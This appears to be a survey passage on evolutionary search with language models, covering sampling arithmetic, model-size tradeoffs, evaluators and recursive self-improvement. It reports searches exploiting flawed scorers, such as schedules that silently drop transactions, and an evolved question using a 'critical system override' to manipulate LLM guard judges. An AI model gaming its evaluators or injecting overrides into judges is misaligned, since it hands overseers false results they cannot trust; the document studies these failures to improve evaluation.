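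Populations should matter most in a long search where no single line of descent is likely to find all the useful ideas. AlphaEvolve's hardest problems may be like that. Testing this would require running sequential best-of-N on those problems with the same model, hints and budget of thousands of rollouts, which none of these studies did.

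## How results change with a larger model and more search

A fixed budget for a hard problem can pay for either a larger model or more attempts with a smaller one. If evolutionary search can reach results that a language model alone cannot, more search should at least sometimes be able to replace a larger model. This depends mainly on how often the smaller model produces something useful.

### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

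Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and an evaluator recognises a correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes 459 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success. If each has a 5% chance, it takes 90, and if each has no chance, no number of attempts is enough.

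When p is small, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about 4.6/p attempts. A larger model that costs ten times as much per attempt is therefore worth the money only if it raises p by more than roughly tenfold. If it raises p from 0.01 to 0.05, the smaller model is cheaper, because it needs 459 attempts, while the larger model's 90 attempts cost as much as 900 of the smaller model's. But if the smaller model's p is 0.0001 and the larger model's is still 0.05, the smaller model needs about 46,000 attempts and the larger model is far cheaper.

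The value of p changes during an evolutionary search. A model that would almost never write the finished program from scratch may have a fair chance of making the next improvement to a good parent. This is why keeping partial progress saved so many attempts in the five-step example.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts alone affect the share of problems a model solves. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on four math and programming benchmarks. They also ran a DeepSeek model up to 250 times per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real issues from Python projects. The share of issues it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%.

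With enough attempts, all three models beat the score that GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, got in a single attempt. More attempts would have raised GPT-4o's score too. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so the result applies only to problems where there is a way to identify the right answer.

### Where the power law comes from

On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. But when Brown and colleagues averaged over a whole benchmark, they found a much slower improvement. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as k^(−b), which is a power law. (Once most problems are solved, this quantity is nearly the same as the share still unsolved.)

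Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how the failure rate can fall exponentially on each problem but only as a power law across a benchmark. If each attempt has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. On a hypothetical benchmark where every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, this averages 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. A problem with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. The average falls slowly because the easy problems are solved early and the ones that remain have a tiny p.

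More generally, they proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild assumptions, only then. They also found that success on each item followed the exponential curve in real data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. Every jailbreaking prompt worked on the model Llama 3 8B within the budget, so it had no group of very hard prompts, and its average improved faster than any power law.

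The exponent varies a lot between tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates it at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and at 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite runs. Halving the share of unsolved problems takes about 8 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.34, and about 320 times as many with 0.12.

### Early evidence on trading model size for search

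Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, directly compared using compute for a larger model with using it at test time. One test-time method searched with a second model that scored individual reasoning steps, and the other adapted the model's answers to each prompt as it worked. The better method depended on the prompt's difficulty, and choosing between them on that basis made test-time compute more than four times as efficient as best-of-N sampling. At equal total computation, a small model could then outperform one 14 times as large, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. This is consistent with the formula, since extra attempts do little when p is close to zero.

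An earlier study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), found a similar tradeoff with AlphaZero trained to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The compute needed for a given level of play could be calculated directly from the size of the board, and compute during training could replace compute during play according to a simple relationship. Jones had expected compute during play to be much less valuable, and suggested that it substitutes so easily because a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the program's play in all of them.

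Later work confirmed the pattern in small games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that, regardless of board size, each tenfold increase in training compute gave Jones's programs about the same gain in Elo, a rating used to predict who will win. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolated Jones's test-time results using a curve whose slope can change.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar laws in Connect Four and Pentago, but DeepMind's programs for the larger games of Go, chess and shogi fell well below the curve extrapolated from those two games. Either the law does not hold for such different games, or DeepMind's programs would have played better with networks up to a hundred times as large.

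### Can a better search replace a larger model?

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that evolutionary systems rely on expensive models partly because their archives fail to preserve different kinds of solutions. His system, LEVI, first generates several programs that differ in structure and keeps even those that score badly. A MAP-Elites archive then stores the best program of each type. A small model, usually Qwen3-30B, writes about 90% of the edits. LEVI occasionally gives a stronger model good programs of several types and prompts it to write one that belongs to none of those types.

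LEVI beat the best published score on six of seven problems from computer-systems research. The exception was PRISM, where nearly every system gets the same score. LEVI spent $4.50 on most of the seven problems, while the published runs cost $15 to $30 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro.

One of the six wins is on transaction scheduling, where Oved and colleagues found that the benchmark's scorer accepts schedules that leave transactions out. If LEVI used the same scorer, its result corresponds to a schedule 223 steps long. The best complete schedule in their runs took 227 steps, so LEVI could plausibly have reached its result without leaving any transactions out.

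Tanveer also compared four systems with the same small model, 750 evaluations and three runs each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI finished at 67.6, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve and 54.4 for GEPA, which improves candidates through written reflection. The varied starting programs made the largest difference. Without them, LEVI's score fell by about 5.5 points on transaction scheduling. On a problem about scheduling jobs on cheap, interruptible machines, it fell from 50.2 to 42.3, close to the starting score of an unoptimised program.

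His most direct test of substitution compared the full system with a version that lacked the stronger model, giving each $0.50. On transaction scheduling, the small model alone did slightly better, scoring 67.4 against the full system's 64.7. On the interruptible machines, the two versions scored about the same. The third problem was to spread parts of a large model evenly across processors. The small model got stuck at 57.2 in all three runs, while the full system averaged 63.9. The small model kept refining programs with the same structure and never found the better types of program that the stronger model introduced.

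A cheap model was therefore enough when small edits could reach the solution, but a better archive did not make up for ideas the model never proposed. Consistent with this, *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 176 tasks that using only lightweight models saved money but could substantially lower the quality of the solutions. Like LEVI, its system reduces the use of the larger model without removing it. It uses GPT-5 occasionally, for example to combine good programs or to try a new approach when progress stalls, and Qwen3-30B for the rest. The system matched or beat those that used a frontier model throughout, at up to 80% lower cost, and outperformed other ways of mixing cheap and expensive models when each had the same number of calls.

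### What makes a model good at evolving solutions

A model that answers well on the first try does not always improve the most during search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary search on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run, for a total of 72,000 candidates. They measured each model's initial ability as its best score in 12 independent samples.

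A model's initial ability correlated strongly with its final result, but models with similar initial scores could still reach very different results. On a 60-city route problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started with similar scores, but Gemini improved steadily while Mistral kept producing unusual routes that were no better.

The best predictor was how often a model beat the best score so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as initial ability did. This "breakthrough rate" resembles the p that matters inside the loop, but it is partly built into the outcome, since a run that sets more new bests tends to finish higher. The more informative finding is that successful runs made many small improvements in a shrinking region rather than a few large jumps.

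Zhang and colleagues found that novelty did not predict success, which seems to conflict with LEVI's dependence on variety. But LEVI reserves space for novel but weak programs, whereas Zhang and colleagues' search kept only the highest scorers and chose parents from the top fifth, so such programs were rarely kept long enough to be improved. Their study also used models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, and stronger ones may behave differently.

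Training can teach small models some of the skill that evolutionary search requires. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, found that untuned open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters failed to follow evolutionary trajectories and got much weaker results. They ran a model with 397 billion parameters inside OpenEvolve on 371 optimisation tasks and recorded about 157,000 usable steps. Each step pairs the model's input (the task, the parent program, earlier attempts and their scores) with the candidate it wrote next. They then trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on these records.

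The tuned models beat the originals by an average of 10.22% on 22 tasks held out of training. Training on a wider variety of tasks, 355 instead of 15, raised performance on the held-out tasks by 14.1%.

The choice of training examples also mattered. Only 39% of the recorded steps improved on their parent. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those steps alone improved its result on Erdős's overlap problem from 0.4036 to 0.3812 (lower is better). Training on the other steps as well gave 0.4921, which was worse than without training.

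The limit at 9 billion parameters may depend on the harness and budget, because in a different system the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.380957 on that problem without tuning. That is within 0.00004 of AlphaEvolve's result.

### Training the model during the search

That other system, TTT-Discover, was designed to change the model's weights while the model works on a problem. *MELD* (2026) distinguishes this test-time training from test-time scaling, which leaves the weights fixed.

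TTT-Discover runs the usual loop, but after each round it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights so that the next round is more likely to produce the kinds of candidate that scored well. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer, so TTT-Discover gives exponentially more weight to the best candidates. In the formula, drawing more samples increases k, while test-time training is meant to raise p.

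*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which introduced the system, argues that learning has often overtaken search on hard problems such as Go and protein folding. It reports new records on almost every problem attempted, all with an open model.

In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's weights need to change. They kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the training with written notes. One set records how to avoid errors in the code, and the other collects ideas that have raised scores, which the model can adapt to new parents. They compared the search with notes to the search with training and to a plain search with neither, on the overlap problem and two autocorrelation inequalities.

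| Model and method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain search | 0.380957 | 1.505242 | 0.944771 |
| Qwen3-8B, training | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 0.380927 | 1.504329 | 0.949248 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain search | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| gpt-oss-120b, training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
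| gpt-oss-120b, memory | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

Memory gave the best score in every column for both models. It also used 82.8 to 84.6% less computation than training and took about half as long. But Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original paper instead of rerunning them, and some of the differences in score are tiny. Repeated runs on the second autocorrelation problem have shown how much luck can affect a single best score. The memory version also makes extra model calls to select and adapt its notes, so it was not compared with the plain search on an equal budget.

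The table also allows a rough comparison between a larger model and a better method. On the first two problems, the 8-billion-parameter model with memory beat the 120-billion-parameter model with plain search, but on the third, the larger model did better even without memory. The best results all came from combining the larger model with one of the two forms of learning.

A compromise is to train only a small part of the system. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the run what to change in each parent program, and a stronger model with fixed weights writes the code.

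### Is there a scaling law for evolutionary search?

Nobody seems to have published a fitted scaling law for evolutionary search across model sizes. The closest thing is an experiment in *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), in which one model repeatedly revises an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance rose steadily as the number of revision rounds increased from 1 to 12, and it also rose when the revising model changed from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 and then to Opus 4.5. These results rank the three models, but the models' sizes are undisclosed, so the results don't show how quickly performance improves with size. The range of 12 rounds is also short.

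The 30-harness study covered open models from 3 to 120 billion parameters but gave the larger ones fewer rollouts, so it can't separate the effects of size and budget. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of cost. MiMo-V2-Flash, one of LEVI's inexpensive models, has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion at a time.

A better model does not always get a better score. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports results for two generations of Google's Gemini Flash. The newer model improved the scores of both OpenEvolve and TurboEvolve on the first autocorrelation problem but worsened them on the second, from 0.903 to 0.890 for OpenEvolve and from 0.917 to 0.899 for TurboEvolve. *MadEvolve* (2026) used seven models to improve algorithms for cosmology. No model dominated, and lightweight models made competitive contributions even though more of their programs failed to run.

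There is more evidence on the amount of search than on model size. On many tasks, the gains from independent sampling level off early. In Oved and colleagues' comparison by tokens, evolution kept improving after sampling had mostly levelled off. At budgets of 28 to 48 million tokens, the last doubling of the number of samples added at most 3.6% on any task. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, and found that evolution kept improving over 64 proposals while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

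Evolutionary search tends to improve results quickly at first and then irregularly. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) describes 100-iteration runs in several planning domains. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations. The best program appeared by iteration 9 in one domain, but at iteration 50 or later in all the others, and in one case at iteration 99. Stopping at iteration 30 because the curve looked flat would have missed the best program in all but one domain. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 raised the success rate of an evolved control program from 40% to 70%.

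The harness can also cause results to stop improving with more search. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) improved the average best score by 12.3% over the strongest island-based method just by dividing the same number of calls differently among parallel searches. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of candidates to explore in parallel generally grows with the budget. A system that keeps this number fixed as its budget grows would therefore level off sooner than necessary.

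### Why one curve does not extend to general ability

Each of these curves tracks the best score on a problem that someone has already specified, and that score has a maximum. For example, the sum of radii for 26 circles in a square has a largest possible value, which no system can exceed, however capable it is. The size of a gain also doesn't show how hard it was to achieve. In circle packing, the record-setting improvement was far smaller than the one from filling a single gap in a grid.

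Averaging over many problems gives a smoother curve, but its slope depends on the choice of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that adding a group of very hard problems to a benchmark would lower the curve's exponent without any change in the model. For an unsolved problem, what matters is the chance of success per attempt on that problem alone, and nobody knows in advance whether it is one in a thousand or zero.

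Jones explains that search can replace training because a search needs to do well on only one case, and can match a better-trained program there with a modest amount of compute. But replacing training with search gives up the improvement that training would bring on every other case. An evolutionary run with fixed weights includes no training. Test-time training does change the weights, but Lee and colleagues point out that existing systems fit those changes to a single task and then discard them.

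The tuned models are an exception, because experience from some problems improved their results on others. The gain was modest, at about 10%, and every held-out task was another optimisation problem with an evaluator. The result shows that skill at this kind of search can carry over between scored problems, which is much less than general ability.

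## Tasks without a reliable automatic score

Evolutionary search improves whatever its evaluator rewards, so it can only work on tasks that someone has found a way to score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that a system like AlphaEvolve can only do science in domains that have evaluators. General superhuman ability would have to reach well beyond those domains, to tasks such as choosing a research question or running a hospital.

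Evaluators also differ in how much a high score proves.

| Evaluator | What a high score shows | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may not match what people meant | AlphaProof's check of the Kakeya formula |
| Program execution | The candidate did well on the checks and inputs in the code | The code may leave out a rule or an input | Circle packing, transaction scheduling |
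| Simulation | The candidate does well in a model of the world | The model may differ from the world | Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines |
| Physical experiment | The candidate worked under laboratory conditions | The laboratory may differ from real use | Drug candidates in cell cultures |
| Human or model judgement | The judge preferred the candidate | The judge may have poor taste or make mistakes | Research hypotheses, images |

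Checks that run a program differ in how much they guarantee. A program that checks a Ramsey graph examines every group of points that could break the rules, so a pass proves that the graph is valid. Testing a sorting routine on 50 lists doesn't guarantee that it will sort another list correctly.

A search that needs thousands of scores is impractical if each one takes weeks of laboratory work, whereas a circle-packing checker finishes in an instant. Someone also has to turn the aim into a score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists this among the jobs that AlphaEvolve leaves to mathematicians, along with interpreting the constructions and proving general theorems from them.

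### The transaction-scheduling exploit

One of Oved and colleagues' five tasks was to order database transactions, in three workloads of 100 each, so that they all finish as early as possible. The score was 10⁶/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to complete. EvoX's best program had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result.

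AdaEvolve's program scheduled one of the 100 transactions in each workload and skipped the rest. The evaluator's validity check only tested whether the schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, so a schedule with a single transaction passed. Nothing in the code checked that the schedule's length was 100.

OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap less obviously. It completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. Its score of 4,973 was 13% higher than that of the best complete schedule. A gain that size looks like ordinary progress, so people are less likely to suspect it than a fourfold jump.

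Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches found the extreme version, so a researcher who ran one search would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, or about 15% with three searches. Oved and colleagues conclude that the usual small experiments would rarely expose the flaw.

The flaw may already have distorted the single-search ranking, though. AdaEvolve led with an average of 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If the two searches that exploited the flaw each scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 averaged only about 3,900, and it would have come last without those two.

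### Why more search exposes more errors

Repeated attempts raise the chance of finding an exploit as well as a solution. If each candidate independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw, a search of 200 candidates has a 2% chance of finding an exploit, and 40 such searches have a 55% chance.

No legitimate candidate can score better than the shortest possible complete schedule, though. A candidate that exploits the scorer can, and after that no legitimate candidate can replace it as the best.

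Evolution can make this worse than independent sampling does. A program that drops five transactions may score slightly better than a complete one, and a program that drops 45 may score better still. The harness keeps each of these steps and builds on it, which makes long exploits much easier to find, as well as long solutions.

Oved and colleagues see a benefit in this, since running many searches also tests the benchmark. Researchers can add the missing check and run the search again if someone notices the problem and knows what the check should have been.

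### Exploits in mathematical searches

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. Some flaws arose because an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers, it would accept (x − 0.5)² − 0.01, which is at least 0.24 at every whole number but negative between 0.4 and 0.6.

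A stricter evaluator usually takes longer to run. On a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform last change sign, the researchers tried two verifiers. The one that used rounded arithmetic was fast but could accept invalid solutions, while the one that used exact fractions was slower but more reliable.

They took similar care over a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of operations, so they moved a cloud of points in very small steps and rigorously checked which points stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the resulting sofa's volume at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81, which still exceeds the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

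A score can also be correct but cover only part of the task. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt specified a construction that worked for every grid size n, but the evaluator scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found an optimal construction for those sizes, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

One strange exploit came from a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The prizes were $0, $100 and $110, and the evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

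Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that would guarantee $110 from guards who followed the rules. These questions earned only $83 on average, because the guard models often got convoluted questions wrong. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later questions were attempts to override the guards' instructions rather than solve the puzzle. The winning question included a "critical system override" and an instruction to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110 every time.

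The guards were cheap models, chosen because scoring one program took 72 calls. A stronger model would probably have been harder to trick and better at answering the honest questions. But a judge's cost limits how often a search can use it, so a long search will tend to rely on a weaker judge than its designers could afford for a single decision.

### Repeated sampling with imperfect tests

Flawed tests limit what extra attempts can achieve even without evolution. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this on two benchmarks of short programming exercises. They took solutions that passed each benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. One typical faulty solution was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error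 because they contained only whole numbers.

Suppose that on some task each attempt has a probability c of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing the tests. If a system keeps sampling until something passes, its answer is correct with probability

c / (c + f).

If c and f are both 5%, this is 50%. More attempts raise the chance of getting an answer but not the chance that the answer is right.

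Weaker models produced more false passes, consistently enough that some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. This qualifies the more hopeful results on repeated sampling. The DeepSeek model's 56% on SWE-bench Lite, for example, may include some false passes.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often small. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a false pass loses C points, accepting an answer raises the expected score only when its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C), which is 80% for C = 4. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later passes come mainly from hard tasks, where more of them are false. With C = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. For some models it was much higher when the penalty for a false pass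 was small.

The study used independent samples and pass-or-fail tests. Evolution could do worse, as in the transaction-scheduling case, because selection can raise f during the run. But a researcher looking for a discovery needs only one correct result and can take time to examine the finalists. If one in 50 accepted candidates is genuine and an exact check exists, finding a genuine one will take about 50 checks on average. The ceiling is therefore most serious where no better check exists, or where using one is impractical even for the finalists.

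### Formal verification as an evaluator

A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from fixed rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as the main exception to their limit, because a wrong proof cannot pass. If the checker fails to confirm a correct proof, the system can try again.

Researchers can use the same idea to check evolved programs. CryptOpt, a system for speeding up cryptographic code, randomly rewrites low-level instructions, times each version on the target processor and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then proves that the final version computes the same function as the original for every possible input, and researchers have proved the checker correct. The search uses running time as a gradual score, and the proof rules out errors that tests might miss. CryptOpt uses no language model, but one could write the edits, and nobody would have to trust it because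 the checker would still verify the result.

The proof still has to be within reach of the available tools. Georgiev and colleagues were able to use AlphaProof to formalise their three-dimensional Kakeya result only because a library of machine-checked mathematics already contained everything the proof needed. A nearly correct proof also earns no credit, so a search that relied on proofs alone would lose the advantage of partial progress.

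A deeper problem is deciding what to prove. Suppose the specification for transaction scheduling had required the output to list each transaction at most once, but not to include every transaction. AdaEvolve's one-transaction schedule would satisfy it, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof. Formal verification removes mistakes in checking a requirement, but people still have to know the requirement and state it completely, and nobody knows how to do that for what makes a research hypothesis promising.

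### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist applies an evolutionary loop to hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) says the system, built with its Gemini models, repeatedly generates, debates and evolves ideas for a scientific problem. Several AI agents criticise the hypotheses, rank them in a tournament loosely modelled on peer debate, and refine them (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026). According to LabCritics' *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper*, most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses, for example by comparing them with published papers and databases of molecules and proteins.

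The tournament replaces the automatic score. Winning it shows that the system's judges preferred a hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is true. In Google's automated evaluations, hypotheses kept scoring higher with more test-time compute. But those scores are also a proxy, so the gains could partly reflect hypotheses that are more convincing but no more likely to be right.

Laboratory results are better evidence. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three cases:

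- For acute myeloid leukaemia, the system suggested existing drugs and combinations that killed cancer cells in the laboratory at clinically relevant concentrations.
- For liver fibrosis, it ranked possible drug targets, and some showed activity against scarring in organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown tissue.
- In a study of antimicrobial resistance, it proposed a mechanism for transferring genes between bacteria that collaborators at Imperial College London had already discovered but not yet published.

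*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that scientists had taken years to work out the bacterial mechanism, which makes the system's result striking. Their answer was unpublished, so the model is less likely to have memorised it. But the system reproduced a human discovery, and earlier papers and the scientists' choice of question may have given it much of what it needed.

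The other two cases involve new predictions, but success in cells or organoids is a long way from treating patients. Clinical Laboratory International says only that the ideas hold up in "preliminary laboratory experiments". *Nature* published the work in May 2026 alongside a paper on a similar system called Robin. Nature Asia (2026) reports that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and that both teams expect scientists will always be involved. *Nature* also ran a companion piece titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans", according to Summarised Essays' *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026).

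Successful experiments on highly ranked ideas do not show how much the tournament contributed, because the same base model might have suggested equally good drugs when prompted once. A laboratory would also have to test low-ranked ideas, or ideas from the same model without a tournament, to measure that contribution.

A judge that is often wrong can still be valuable. Suppose one proposed hypothesis in 1,000 is true, and a judge approves 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Fewer than 1% of the approved hypotheses are true, but that is about nine times the original rate. If the judge approves only 1% of the false ones, 8% of the approved hypotheses are true. If it approves only 0.1% of them, the share rises to 47%, and a laboratory that tests ten approved hypotheses should expect nearly five to be true.

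A laboratory can benefit a great deal from an inaccurate judge because it tests the selected ideas by experiment before accepting them. Without experiments, more than 99% of the ideas from a search guided by the first judge would be wrong. Finding rare discoveries requires a much more accurate judge than finding common ones.

### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Picbreeder was a website where, from 2008 to about 2016, people evolved pictures with no set goal. Small neural networks generated the pictures, and random mutation altered the networks. Users picked the offspring they liked, published the results, and could build on one another's work. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the users with vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

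The Picbreeder replication is useful because it isolates selection. The mutations were still random, and the model only chose among the results. Lehman and colleagues' bug-fixing test showed that a language model can produce better mutations, but it did not involve selection.

In each session, the model could start from scratch or from one of up to 100 published pictures. In each of 20 generations, it chose parents from 15 pictures, and at the end it published one picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rated the published pictures. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each set-up six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the results with the records of 9,758 pictures from the original site.

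The human collection scored higher than the model's on most measures of quality and diversity. People also made bigger changes between published pictures. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a comparable one from the model went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. The model often published dozens of near-copies. It also kept returning to the same few pictures as starting points, which *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) calls "stubborn favoritism". This persisted even when the researchers randomized every choice within a session, so that the model only chose the starting picture and rated the results.

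Several changes helped a little. Choosing at random up to a quarter of the time increased variety with little loss of recognisable objects. Giving the model a memory of one previous step reduced duplicates, but with a memory of ten steps, several runs produced large numbers of soda cans viewed from above.

Assigning the sessions 1,000 different personalities gave the highest score for variety of meaning, which the researchers measured by having a model caption each picture and calculating how widely the captions spread. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in those collections were meaningless, high-frequency patterns, which seem to have drawn unusually varied captions. The search therefore scored well partly by producing noise, although no one had told it to optimise the measure.

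The comparison is limited because thousands of people used the original site over several years, and prompting one model with different personalities may not produce comparable variety. The claim that people made more evocative pictures rests partly on the researchers' own judgement, and they suggest studies with human judges. They also had to fix sessions at 20 generations because the models otherwise published pictures almost immediately.

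Even so, the result is directly relevant to the theoretical argument that language models can judge what is interesting. According to the same paper, ordinary evolution fails to recreate Picbreeder's pictures when a program scores candidates by their similarity to the target. People found those pictures by keeping images that looked worthwhile for other reasons. If a model can't yet do that with pictures, an evolutionary search that relies on its judgement may miss the stepping stones to a distant scientific idea.

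### Will judgement remain the limit?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which is a reason for optimism. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* builds a benchmark from problems that are hard to solve but that a simple program can check. A model that writes good code could write many such checkers itself, which would allow evolutionary search to be used on tasks that nobody has had time to set up. People spent hours on the evaluators in Georgiev and colleagues' project, so automating that work could matter a great deal.

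A model that writes the evaluator may also repeat its own mistakes. If it misreads a task when writing a solution, it may misread it the same way when writing the test. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left model-written tests as an open question. They suggest that such tests could also reject correct solutions and widen the gap between weak and strong models. In transaction scheduling, the missing check would have been easy to write once someone realised it was missing, but none of these experiments measures how well a model notices such gaps.

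Better models are not always better judges of what is interesting. In the Picbreeder replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than smaller Gemini and Qwen models, which drifted towards noise. But the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro because it was more prone to keep perfecting particular images. This is evidence against assuming steady improvement, though two generations of one company's model on one task can't establish a trend.

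Real-world results could improve a judge model in ways that its own opinions cannot. If a model ranks drug candidates, its developers can eventually use laboratory results to check whether highly ranked candidates succeed more often than low-ranked ones. They can do the same for engineering designs and forecasts. Choices between research programmes are much harder to check, because the outcome may take decades and nobody learns what the rejected programme would have produced. Some experimental systems revise the evaluator as their agents improve, but they still need a way to determine whether the new evaluator is better than the old one.

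## Experiments in which the search improves AI systems

The case that language models combined with evolutionary search could reach superhuman intelligence is much stronger if the search can improve the AI system that runs it, because a better system should find the next improvement sooner. A search for better circle packings, by contrast, does not make the system better at anything else. Whether self-improvement leads to dramatic gains depends on how the pace of improvement changes from one round to the next.

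### When improvement compounds

Suppose a system takes 10 days to find its first improvement, and each improvement makes it 10% faster at finding more. The easy improvements come first, so each one also takes more work than the last.

If each round makes the work 10% faster but the next round takes 20% more work, each round lasts 1.2/1.1 times as long as the one before. With a first round of 10 days, the second takes 10.9 days and the tenth takes 21.9, so the loop slows down. If each round takes only 5% more work than the last, the ratio is 1.05/1.1, the tenth round takes 6.6 days, and the loop keeps speeding up. In theory, infinitely many rounds would fit into 220 days, though in practice something else would run out first.

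After ten rounds, both systems work about 2.6 times as fast as they did at the start, so a large total gain doesn't show that a loop compounds. Evidence of compounding would be later improvements that take less time or money than earlier ones of the same size.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition for AI research in general. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A rises, and C the capability of the resulting models. An elasticity, ε(Y, X), is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

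ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product represents the feedback loop through the models, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which find better algorithms. If the total is below 1, doubling A less than doubles Ȧ, so the percentage growth rate of A falls as A grows.

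The condition can also hold for a while and then fail, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This happens if AI speeds up only one part of the work and the other parts come to take up most of the time, or if the part that AI improves has little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

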